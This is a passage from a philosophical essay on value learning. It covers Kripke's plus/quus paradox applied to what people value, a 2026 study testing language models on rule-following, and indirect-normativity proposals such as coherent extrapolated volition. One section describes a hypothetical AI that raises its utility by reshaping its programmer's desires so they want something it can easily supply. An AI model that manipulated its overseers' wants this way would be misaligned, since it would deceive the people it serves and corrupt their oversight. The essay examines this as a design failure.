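McDowell offers the most serious reply. He thinks the pattern may lie in us. In Tsu's example, a Chinese person sees filial piety when an elderly man dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice what they have in common without understanding why they are pious. On this view, people learn such concepts by coming to share others' interests and feelings, so the acts themselves need not have a common feature. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell adds that a hidden formula would explain very little. Pupils see a few examples, with some talk about why each is the thing to do, and then go on to new cases. This ability is remarkable, but guessing a universal formula from so little teaching would be no less remarkable.

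Learnability requires some regularity in how people respond, because otherwise the pupils would apply what they were taught to new cases in different ways. McDowell's reply shows that it doesn't also require a pattern in the acts considered apart from people.

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness is special to value. He finds no direct argument for it in the literature. Its defenders argue that evaluative words "outrun" descriptions, because a person given only the non-evaluative features of past cases can't reliably tell which new cases are cruel. But the same seems true of "painful", and philosophers have had great trouble defining even "horse" or "red" in other terms. Some biological terms are similar. Removing a gene may leave an animal's development unchanged because another gene has the same function, so a term for a body structure may not match any one arrangement of genes. If horses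 and cruelty are alike in this respect, the failure to define cruelty is little reason to think a machine could not learn to recognise it, since machines already recognise horses.

### What a statistical learner could use

No learner can learn a function that has no pattern. Suppose a table marks each of eight outcomes as good or not good, and a learner has seen seven of the verdicts. Two tables fit those verdicts, one marking the eighth outcome as good and the other as not good. If both were equally likely at the start, they still are. Likewise, with more outcomes, exactly half of the tables that fit the verdicts seen so far mark any given unseen outcome as good.

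A value function can be learned from far fewer examples if it is known to follow a simple pattern. Suppose that 300 yes-or-no features describe each outcome but its value depends on only three of them, and the learner knows this without knowing which three. There are 4,455,100 ways to choose three features. Three features have eight possible combinations, so there are 256 ways to assign a yes-or-no verdict to each combination. This makes about 1.14 billion candidate functions at most. The chance that a candidate that is wrong about more than 1% of outcomes agrees with 2,550 randomly chosen verdicts is less than 0.99²⁵⁵⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. Across all the candidates, the chance that any this inaccurate matches every verdict is below 1%. A learner that picks any candidate matching every verdict will therefore very probably be right about at least 99% of outcomes, provided that they come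 from the same source as the examples.

That proviso is central to the value generalization problem that de Font-Reaulx describes, since an AI might be right about every value a person reveals and still be wrong about the rest. Statistical methods can help where there are many similar cases. Spotify uses other listeners' data to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for highly personal situations, where other people's choices are a poor guide, and he thinks it must fail for unprecedented outcomes. The problem also grows with the AI's power, because a very capable system, unlike one that only chooses songs, needs to be right about how people would value catastrophes that have never happened.

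His solution, as in Miriam's case, is to work out new values from a person's deeper aims and their beliefs about causes. He criticises ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for hiding these links. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu, or for offering her another way to avoid it.

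This seems right for most catastrophes, since they destroy things we already care about. But the chain of reasons has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who observed that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The values at the end of the chain still need a pattern of their own. If avoiding pain is one of these values, a learner may be able to find its pattern in facts about bodies and nerves, but Little would expect no such pattern for avoiding cruelty, if that is another.

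A learner might still succeed if the pattern exists only in evaluative terms. Suppose that whether an outcome is acceptable depends only on whether it is cruel and whether it is fair. There are four combinations, so a learner that already has these two labels could learn the whole function from four verdicts, one for each combination. The difficulty is then in assigning the labels, because someone or something must decide whether a new outcome is cruel.

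Roberts thinks that an outsider could not learn to do this by imitation. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, she argues that if a matching non-evaluative class existed, an outsider who did not engage with insiders' evaluations could still learn where they apply a concept, and she finds this implausible. A machine that used only camera images and sound to sort new acts as well as competent people do would be strong evidence against her. Its program would be a finite non-evaluative rule, at least for the range of acts on which it succeeded. A defender of shapelessness could reply that the acts have no real similarity and merely set off the same response in the machine. This reply might save the philosophical thesis, but it would not affect whether machines can learn the concept. A language model would be a less clear test, because its training text contains the word "cruel" and many examples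 of insiders using it.

### When several functions fit

The learner also needs to know which function to learn, and Williamson's other objection to Jackson concerns this. Jackson wanted to explain the meaning of moral words through "folk morality", the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. On his account, we write all these beliefs as one long statement and replace "right", "fair" and the other moral words with variables. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, is true if some set of properties can take the variables' places. "Right" then refers to the property that takes the place of the variable that replaced the word.

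This works only if exactly one set of properties fits. Williamson objects that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some set fits, it may also be weak enough for several to fit. Adding beliefs to folk morality reduces the number of sets that fit, but it can also leave none. For example, there are 256 ways to mark each of eight acts as right or not right. If folk morality consists only of definite verdicts on five of the acts, 2³ = 8 of these ways fit. If it gives verdicts on all eight, only one fits. If it also includes a general principle that conflicts with one of those verdicts, none fits.

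We can't use Jackson's disjunction to choose between the eight candidates. For each one, we can list the acts that are right under it, describe them fully and join the descriptions with "or". All eight therefore have a descriptive equivalent, but they differ on which acts are right, so they are not just the same ranking on different scales.

One possible solution is to prefer the most natural candidate. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a passage from Williamson's 2025 book in which two groups draw different evaluative distinctions and may still disagree about whose is more natural. According to the commentary, Williamson holds that "Properties are cheap" and that inquiry aims to state truths in a very natural language. Learners that favour simple hypotheses do something similar, as do people who ignore bizarre ways of continuing a pattern. But Tsu points out that we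 can't say whether things are similar without choosing a measure of similarity, and jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and very different on others.

Naturalness can rule out a function whose evaluations change on arbitrary dates. It helps much less in choosing between the two rules for Anna's Saturdays, because counting friends and counting hours outdoors are both natural.

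## What could make one function a person's own

Counting friends and counting hours outdoors both fit Anna's scores for her three Saturdays. A fact about her mind that the scores don't show might still make one of these rules hers. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argues that such a fact is hard to find, even for addition. He drew the argument from Wittgenstein's later work, though Wittgenstein never put it in quite this form.

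### Addition and quaddition

Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. (If you have, pick a larger number, since there is always one you haven't reached.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that until now you have used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

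Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quaddition. If you meant quaddition and want to go on using "+" as before, you should answer 5.

The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* show how odd this is with an example from a bookshop. Two textbooks cost $68 and $57, and you tell yourself that you owe $5. That is plainly false, but it would have been true if you had meant quaddition. The notes add that quaddition is as well-defined as addition. Both functions give exactly one answer for every pair of numbers, so the sceptic's argument doesn't depend on any vagueness in them.

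If you say you were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you have always "quounted", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contained 57 or more things. Any further rule you cite will consist of words or symbols, and the same question arises about those. Besides, many people mean addition by "+" without being able to state a procedure for it.

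Kripke's sceptic grants you a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about your mind and behaviour. If you still can't find the fact that made addition the function you meant, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) takes these terms to separate Kripke's sceptic from one who doubts only whether we can know things, though some philosophers dispute this reading.

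Kripke sets two requirements for an answer. The fact it cites must single out addition and show why 125 is the answer you are justified in giving. Almost everyone accepts the first requirement, but philosophers disagree about what the second means.

### Copied minds

The problem concerns the contents of mental states as well as the meanings of words, so it applies directly to what people want. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone wants to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 cigar, and smoking a Café Crème wouldn't satisfy that desire. If nothing settles what accords with a rule, then nothing settles what would satisfy a desire either.

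Suppose that Anna thinks it good when people's lives go well, and that we can put a number on how well each life goes. Nobody has yet copied a mind, so everyone she has ever thought about had a mind unlike any other. At least three functions fit all her judgements:

- *Per head* adds up the wellbeing of everyone who exists.
- *Per mind* does the same but counts identical minds only once.
- *Quus-like* adds up everyone's wellbeing unless someone has copied a mind, in which case the value is 5.

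| Outcome (each life has a wellbeing of 10) | Per head | Per mind | Quus-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 600 different people | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| One person and 999 exact copies living identical lives | 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

The per-head function ranks the copies above the 600 different people, while the other two functions rank them below. The three functions are therefore rival targets rather than one ranking on three scales.

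The parallel with addition is weaker in one respect, because we have a procedure for adding numbers but none for valuing copied minds. Anyone who has learned to add gets 125 for 68 + 57 and regards 5 as a mistake. Kripke himself calls the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild". Some people would count each copied mind separately, others would count the copies as one mind, and many wouldn't know what to say. The sceptic about addition has to explain away an answer that everyone gives, but Anna may not have an answer about copied minds. A reply that defeats the sceptic about addition could therefore fail to settle what she values.

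### What Anna would say

The most obvious reply to Kripke is that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. According to dispositional theories, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. The counterpart for Anna is that her value function consists of the verdicts she would give. Kripke has three objections.

**Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had taken them in, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects also have dispositions they could never display. A glass is fragile enough to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas you would need something like a brain the size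 of the universe to add the largest numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't mean you have the potential to be world champion.

Finitude is less of a problem for value, at least in simple cases. Someone could read Anna any one combination of the 300 yes-or-no features in five minutes, so she may be disposed to give a verdict on each, even though she could never give them all. But an ambitious value learner would have to compare whole futures containing billions of lives. Nobody could describe one of these to Anna in full, so the objection still applies to them.

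**Error.** Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But if dispositions fix meaning, Smith means "addition without carrying", and 28 is the correct answer.

Jared Warren tries to repair the theory by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the speaker isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could mean a quus-like function but give the sum in all these situations by miscalculating. To rule this out, Warren would have to add that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain. The objection is less decisive than it looks, because on Warren's theory anyone with that stable disposition means addition, so he can deny that the case is possible.

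His repair doesn't help a value learner much, though. Suppose Anna reliably gives the same score, even when sober and rested, to an accident that injures 1,000 people and one that injures 10,000, because she can't picture the difference. Warren's theory, applied to value, would count this response as part of her values. But an ambitious value learner is supposed to serve people's values better than they do themselves, so it needs some way to treat a stable response as a mistake.

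**Normativity.** If you meant addition, you *should* answer 125, whether or not you will. Kripke objects that a disposition is only a fact about what you will do. Several philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that meaning implies anything about what people ought to do. They think an answer can be incorrect without there being any obligation to avoid it. Even if they are right about words, a similar worry remains about values. If Anna were wondering what to think about copied minds, a reliable prediction of what she was going to say wouldn't answer her question.

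If Anna would give the same verdict on an unseen outcome however we asked, her dispositions settle its value. But her verdict on copied minds may depend on whether she first hears about a bereaved family or a warehouse of computers, in which case her dispositions give several functions, one for each way of asking. If she would give no verdict, they give none. One common proposal is to use the verdicts she would reach under ideal conditions, but the choice of those conditions needs a separate defence.

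### The more natural candidate

David Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke was correct. He says that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who quadds starts doing something different, and nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do that (Lewis 1983, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He supports this with his view that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition has to join two unlike cases. If several functions fit what a person says and does, the best interpretation assigns the most natural one.

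Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness suited to physical properties, such as electric charge, can also cover mathematical functions. Another objection is that you know immediately that 125 fits what you meant by "+", without comparing hypotheses to see which is the most natural. This objection matters less for a value learner, which has to interpret Anna from outside and has no such immediate knowledge. A third, more relevant objection is that if the structure of reality selects the function, it is unclear what Anna contributes to making it hers.

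As with Anna's Saturdays, naturalness would rule out an arbitrary candidate, here the quus-like function, but would probably not decide between per head and per mind. Which of those two seems more natural depends on how we describe the world. Per mind can seem to need an extra clause about duplicates, but if we start with a collection of distinct minds, per head needs the extra clause, to specify how many times each mind occurs.

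In some mathematical cases, a strong enough condition leaves only one candidate. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, studied functions that turn one list into another, such as reversing its order. (This is Owen Lewis, not the philosopher.) They consider two conditions:

1. Replacing the items in a list and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then making the replacements.
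2. Deleting all items of some kind and then applying the function gives the same result as applying it and then deleting them.

If a function meets both conditions, the single example [2, 3] → [3, 2] determines what it does to every list. The first condition implies that the function reverses every two-item list. For [2, 4, 3], deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the answer. Deleting the 3 shows that 4 comes before 2, and deleting the 2 shows that 3 comes before 4, so the answer must be [3, 4, 2]. A quus-like function that reverses pairs but leaves longer lists unchanged breaks the second condition.

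We could similarly require, for value, that the amount a life adds never depends on who else exists. Per head meets this condition and per mind doesn't, because under per mind a copy adds 10 if it is the only one of its kind and nothing if the original also exists. But Anna's past judgements fit a weaker condition just as well, namely that the value of a life doesn't depend on who else exists *unless one of them is a copy*, so we would need a reason to think that her values meet the stronger one. Lewis and colleagues concede the same point about lists, saying that their symmetries could face their own sceptical regress.

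### Correction by other people

Perhaps other people's corrections set the standard for a right answer. A teacher marks a child wrong for answering 5 to 68 + 57, and a shopkeeper who adds $68 and $57 to get $5 soon loses money. On this view, your answer can be wrong even though you are disposed to give it. That would explain why Smith is wrong, since his classmates carry when they add and he doesn't.

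Appealing to the community only postpones the sceptic's question. The whole community has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so we can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only on pairs no one has added. Wright (1984) accepts a "thinner" notion of correct usage but holds that a community ultimately fares no better than someone with a private language when it comes to objective meaning.

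Communities also correct values less uniformly than they correct sums. Most would tell Anna that she was wrong to enjoy cruelty, but few would tell her that she was wrong to prefer the hills to a party. Their corrections might determine a single function for widely shared moral judgements, but not for the values peculiar to her. Communities have not yet agreed on a standard for correcting her values about copied minds, so their corrections determine no function there. If her family and her colleagues later develop different standards, their corrections will determine two different functions.

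Claudine Verheggen defends a weaker social view, on which a speaker must have communicated with others but need not mean the same things by their words. This view fits values better, since Anna can disagree with everyone she knows. It explains how Anna can have standards at all, but not whether those standards count heads or minds.

In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) use Wittgenstein's ideas to argue that whatever keeps people aligned with one another can guide developers who build training data sets or write fixed restrictions for a model. That could help a system continue people's existing practices, but it offers no guidance where people have no common practice.

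### Living without the fact

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, agrees with the sceptic that there is no fact about what a person means. He rejects the further conclusion that nobody means anything, which he calls "insane and intolerable". Instead, he describes when we are entitled to say that someone means something. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, we may say that a woman means green by "green" if we observe, in enough cases, that she uses the word as we do. Saying such things is useful because it lets us distinguish grocers who will give us five apples when we ask for five from those whose habits might turn quus-like.

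Critics reply that this solution needs the kind of fact it gives up. Suppose the rule for using "Jones means addition" is to say it when Jones's answers agree with ours. A sceptic can suggest a different rule, on which before next Tuesday we should say it when the answers agree, and after that when they disagree. Some fact has to make the first rule the one we follow. Boghossian and others conclude that one can't deny all facts about meaning and still explain what talk about meaning is for.

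If we applied Kripke's solution to value learning, engineers could say that a system "has Anna's values" once its verdicts agreed with hers in enough cases. A system that counted heads and one that counted minds would both meet this standard, and there would be no fact about which was right about copied minds. The solution therefore wouldn't determine a function on unseen outcomes.

George Wilson proposes a different reading, on which facts about meaning exist but are settled only over time. Critics object that this reduces to subjectivism, or that it fails to answer the original challenge. If something similar is true of values, the target for copied minds may not exist yet during the learner's training. The learner could also influence what the target becomes. If millions of people consulted assistants that counted each mind once, they might come to count minds that way themselves, and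 the assistants would then appear to have been right all along.

### Grasp as a basic fact

The sceptic wants a fact that we can describe without mentioning meaning, such as a pattern of behaviour, a mental image or a feeling. Non-reductionists reject this demand and say that meaning addition is a fact in its own right. Kripke called the idea desperate because it leaves the nature of this mental state "completely mysterious". He also couldn't see how a finite mental state could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had simply assumed that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind.

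McDowell thinks the mistake comes earlier, in assuming that whatever is in your mind needs interpreting before it can guide what you do. A person who understands "+" just adds, without interpreting it. Similarly, he thinks a kind person sees what a situation requires without consulting a formula.

Boghossian, who has some sympathy with non-reductionism, points to a regress. To follow a rule, it seems, you must infer from the rule what to do in this case. But inferring is itself rule-following, so each inference would require another. Alexander Miller replies that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule they accept directly, without inference. That is plausible for addition, which teachers train people to do, but it is harder to say what training Anna has had that applies to copied minds.

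Non-reductionism can give exactly one function on unseen outcomes. If Anna has grasped what matters about people's lives, this grasp might settle the value of a copy even though she has never considered the question. But the view gives no independent way to tell whether her grasp extends to copies or only to the kinds of lives she knows about.

Boghossian argues from the finitude problem that if there are definite facts about meaning, they can't supervene on facts that don't involve meaning. If the same were true of values, two people with identical brains, histories and surroundings could have different value functions, and no scan or record of behaviour would reveal the difference. Non-reductionists don't have to accept Boghossian's conclusion. William Child, for example, holds that one can refuse to explain meaning in other terms without denying supervenience. Value learning needs something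 like Child's position to be right.

Hannah Ginsborg says that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to regard those uses as appropriate, without needing a rule in mind. If Anna noticed that she had given the accidents with 1,000 and 10,000 injuries the same score and thought this inappropriate, a learner would have some reason to treat it as a mistake. Ginsborg's account doesn't fully answer Kripke, since the uses that a person regards as appropriate still fit more than one function. For example, if Anna finds neither verdict on copied minds more appropriate than the other, functions that give either verdict still fit.

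### A test for language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turn the problem into experiments on language models. They liken a model's training data to your past sums. A high score on new test questions shows only that the model can handle some additional cases, so they look for signs that it has a general rule and can apply it. They tested ten models with publicly available weights and up to 70 billion parameters.

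One experiment used 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a second problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. The researchers also gave the models the second problem on its own, and repeated the test with numbers of up to 13 digits.

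| Model | Solves the second problem on its own | Applies its own formula | Applies it with up to 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models look almost equal in the first column but differ by 15 points in the second. The fall in the last column is harder to interpret, because Qwen3-32B's score for solving the problems on their own also drops to 36.4% when the numbers are this large. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the calculation rather than from applying a formula.

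Another experiment gave the models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39% with 35-digit numbers. Its correct answers often didn't come from its steps. For 55,900 + 40,560 it gave the right total, 96,460, but the steps it had written lead to 100,000. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its final step. (The paper is inconsistent about how often the whole record was right for five-digit numbers. The main text gives 24 of the 90 correct sums, and an appendix gives none.)

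Barman and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76% right within that range and none right with 21 or 22 digits. When they added position markers, which help the model line up the columns but contain no instructions for carrying, it got 92% right within the range, 73% with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24. The same kind of examples led to very different behaviour on longer sums, depending on how the model represented them. A value learner's built-in assumptions could have just as much influence on how it interprets copied minds, whether or not those assumptions match anything in Anna.

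The researchers say the problem of plus and quus predicts the collapse on longer numbers, but this is doubtful because Kripke's argument makes no prediction about how well anyone will do. A person who gets a 35-digit sum wrong usually still means addition, and a model that had learned quaddition would answer 5 instead of making various mistakes. The experiments do show that correct answers are poor evidence that a model has used the rule in its prompt. But they can't show which rule it has, because even a longer test is finite, and the researchers make the same complaint about earlier work. The experiments also reveal little about the strongest current systems, because the models were fairly small and the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning was off in the main tests.

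A similar test of values would also lack an answer key. The researchers could mark the sums because everyone agrees on the results of addition, but there is no agreed answer for copied minds. They could still check the steps separately from the answer. A system would state the principle behind its verdicts on ordinary lives, and the researchers would check whether its verdict on copies followed from that principle. A system that counted heads and one that counted minds could both pass, even though they gave different verdicts on copies.

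## Defining the function by what reflection would conclude

Nobody knows how many prime numbers are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, but "the number of primes below that limit" still refers to exactly one number. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses this example to explain how someone could define a value function without being able to state its rule, by describing a process of reflection and defining the function as whatever that process would output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

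Kripke's sceptic could find nothing in a person's past that settles how to apply a rule to new cases. Perhaps the answer Anna would reach after careful thought settles what copied minds are worth to her, which would also explain how her present verdicts can be wrong. But this defines a single function only if there is a single answer she would reach.

### A calculator that cannot print its question

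Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a failed design in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). A programmer tries to build an AI that does what the programmer wants, and its utility function turns out like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
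| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

Suppose the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. The AI can score higher by making the programmer strongly want Y, such as iron atoms, and then making a lot of Y. Ignoring the strength of the desire doesn't help, because the AI still gains by making the programmer want something it is certain it can supply. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer would stop it from even talking to them, since conversation changes people.

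Yudkowsky explains the mistake with two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", an ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3, and it can get this wrong. A self-fulfilling calculator works out what it will display. It can't be wrong, because whatever it displays becomes the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator. We don't think a future is good just because the people in it want whatever it contains.

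He then imagines that the ordinary calculator wants to build an AI that will give the right answer. The calculator can't examine its own transistors, so it can't print out the question, and the AI has to find the question in the transistors and answer it. If the AI's goal were only to match its answer to whatever the calculator was asking, it could change the question, as the other AI changed the programmer.

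According to Yudkowsky, "right" names a fixed question, which includes how to save one's people, how everyone can have more fun, and many other things that nobody could list. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. A pill that changes how many apples you think there are doesn't change the number, and a pill that makes you want to kill people doesn't make killing right. Your actual brain determines which question you are asking, and the question stays the same when you imagine having a different brain.

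*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, another of his 2008 essays, describes a man called Bob whose morality is a "compact folded specification" instead of a list of verdicts. Bob can therefore be wrong about what his own morality implies, for example because he falsely believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world. In our earlier terms, Bob's brain contains a rule, but he doesn't know most of the function it generates.

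A commenter on the calculator essay suggested a simpler repair, defining human values by facts from before anyone switched the AI on. This seems to deal with the tampering, although Yudkowsky had said that no patch could. But a definition that only records what people wanted then would also preserve their mistakes. To correct them, it would have to specify how people's views would develop.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned Yudkowsky about this in the comments. Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" meaning that I would try to do X if I were fully informed, and Yudkowsky had rejected the summary. Ord then described Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no argument would change her mind after that. Ord asked whether her fixed question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered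 that it consists of her present concern and her responsiveness to moral arguments, and that "should" refers to where these lead, which may well be everyone's pleasure. This is close to the summary he had rejected, except that it starts from Mary's actual mind, so a pill could not change the answer.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had already defined value by what a better-informed person would want. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a version of them with full and vivid knowledge of their situation, who made no errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want it. In another work, he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

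Railton treats the informed self as an adviser and asks what it would want for the uninformed self. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a library, but could still want their uninformed self to have one.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis wrote that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't want a drug doesn't value it. Under ideal conditions, we imagine the thing as fully as possible.

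Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that we have a reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Being fully rational includes having desires that fit together well. Smith expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation, and he accepts that there would be no such reasons if they didn't.

These accounts would let a value learner treat de Font-Reaulx's smoker as mistaken, since he wouldn't value smoking if he knew how it affected his health. Smith's account requires everyone to converge, whereas a learner that used Railton's account to serve Anna would only need her informed self to have one answer.

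### Extrapolating everyone together

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a collective version of this idea as the initial goal for a very powerful AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is to have box B. The AI would also consider what people would want if they thought faster, if they were more like the people they wished to be, and if they had developed further together.

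In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in an extrapolation:

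- *Spread* means that the result is random or too hard to predict, or that several results are likely.
- *Muddle* means that the person's wishes conflict. Fred might refuse a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At the greatest distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI would act on wishes that many people's extrapolations share. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the most distant extrapolations of ourselves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with them. (Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky moved these rules about agreement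 out of the core proposal, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' initial choices.)

The AI would leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, it would consult a programmer or shut down. The proposal therefore doesn't guarantee a value for every outcome, and an AI following it would sometimes have to recognise that it had no answer to act on.

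### A definition in mathematics

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made the idea more precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, one mathematically models a single human brain and specifies an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function U is whatever function the brain comes up with. Christiano didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

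U is defined even if no one runs this simulation. An AI could try to estimate the simulation's output, just as mathematicians can estimate that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the whole numbers below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is prime.

If the brain model and the environment are exact and nothing in them is random, there is at most one output. The simulated person might go mad or give up without producing a function. If they do produce one that covers every outcome, it meets all three demands on a well-defined target, but it may not belong to the person whose brain was modelled. A room with different books, or an extra century of reflection, might give an equally exact definition with a different output. We can use mathematics to work out what follows from each definition, but not to decide which one to use for Anna.

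### Reading the question off a brain

Yudkowsky's version requires the AI to find a question in a brain. In a follow-up essay, he discusses calculators that multiply 19 by 103. The answer is 1,957, but a cosmic ray hits one calculator and it displays 1,959. Every particle in that calculator has obeyed the laws of physics, so the display is an error only relative to the calculation we took the device to be performing.

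A philosopher commenting as Richard asked what determines which idealised calculation a human brain is performing. If Bob and Sally disagree about a moral question, one of them may have miscalculated, or they may be working on different questions, and Richard asked what facts about them would determine which is true. Another commenter answered that the question is whatever their brains are computing when they think about what they should do. Richard replied that this raises the same problem again, because the same physical events can count as different computations depending on how we idealise them.

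Anna's equal scores for the accidents with 1,000 and 10,000 injuries show the difficulty. We could describe her brain as adding up harm but failing to picture large numbers. We could also describe it as checking whether an accident is very serious, in which case numbers above some level make no difference and her equal scores are not a mistake. An AI would correct her if it adopted the first description but not if it adopted the second.

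One reply was that what we know never fully settles what a physical system is computing, but that engineers also work with imperfect models and their bridges stay up. This is reassuring when all the plausible models lead to the same decision, but here they lead to different decisions about whether to spend more on preventing the larger accident. We can also appeal to the designers' intentions when deciding what a calculator is computing. Human brains came from natural selection, and nobody thinks that when we ask what is right, we are asking what would spread our genes.

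Christiano's definition avoids some of this problem because it uses a simulation of the whole brain instead of a question extracted from it. But the simulated brain has all of Anna's weaknesses and has to notice and correct them itself.

In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that nobody had proposed a satisfactory algorithm, even in principle, for computing people's true values from a description of the universe that includes them. Such an algorithm might be short even if human values are complicated, because the brains it examined would supply the complexity. He added that nobody knew how to do this even for a limited task, such as making a single strawberry with few side effects and then stopping. We can't treat human feedback as the correct answer, because people make mistakes and the AI's actions may interfere with the feedback.

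The algorithm Yudkowsky was looking for has to separate Anna's mistakes from her values. A rule that used physics to predict her verdicts would not be enough, because it would reproduce her mistakes.

### The order of the arguments

Even if everyone agreed on how to idealise a person, reflection might not have a single end point. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments on the calculator essay that people might reach different stable views if they heard the same arguments in different orders. Richard thought this was probably very common, and that if so, there may be no facts about what our moralities are. He also worried that someone who had become immune to argument would count as right about their own morality, however inconsistent their views were.

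In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that once we have checked a proof in a consistent system, we needn't worry that someone will prove the opposite, whereas another argument may reverse the conclusion of a moral argument. For all we know, Dai writes, someone thinking about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next, and their mood or the order of the arguments could determine which conclusion they reach.

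A commenter replied that the Pythagoreans also reasoned carelessly about numbers and split into camps over whether irrational numbers exist, yet later mathematicians were able to make the subject precise. Dai answered that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality and that it may turn out to be impossible, but that he hadn't claimed it was. The Pythagorean example does show that a subject can have answers even when the people studying it are confused. But mathematicians had proofs to help settle their disputes, and the commenter didn't identify anything that could do the same for moral disputes.

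Neither of them measured how often order changes people's considered views, rather than the quick answers psychologists study in framing experiments. We can still work out what would follow if order did change considered views.

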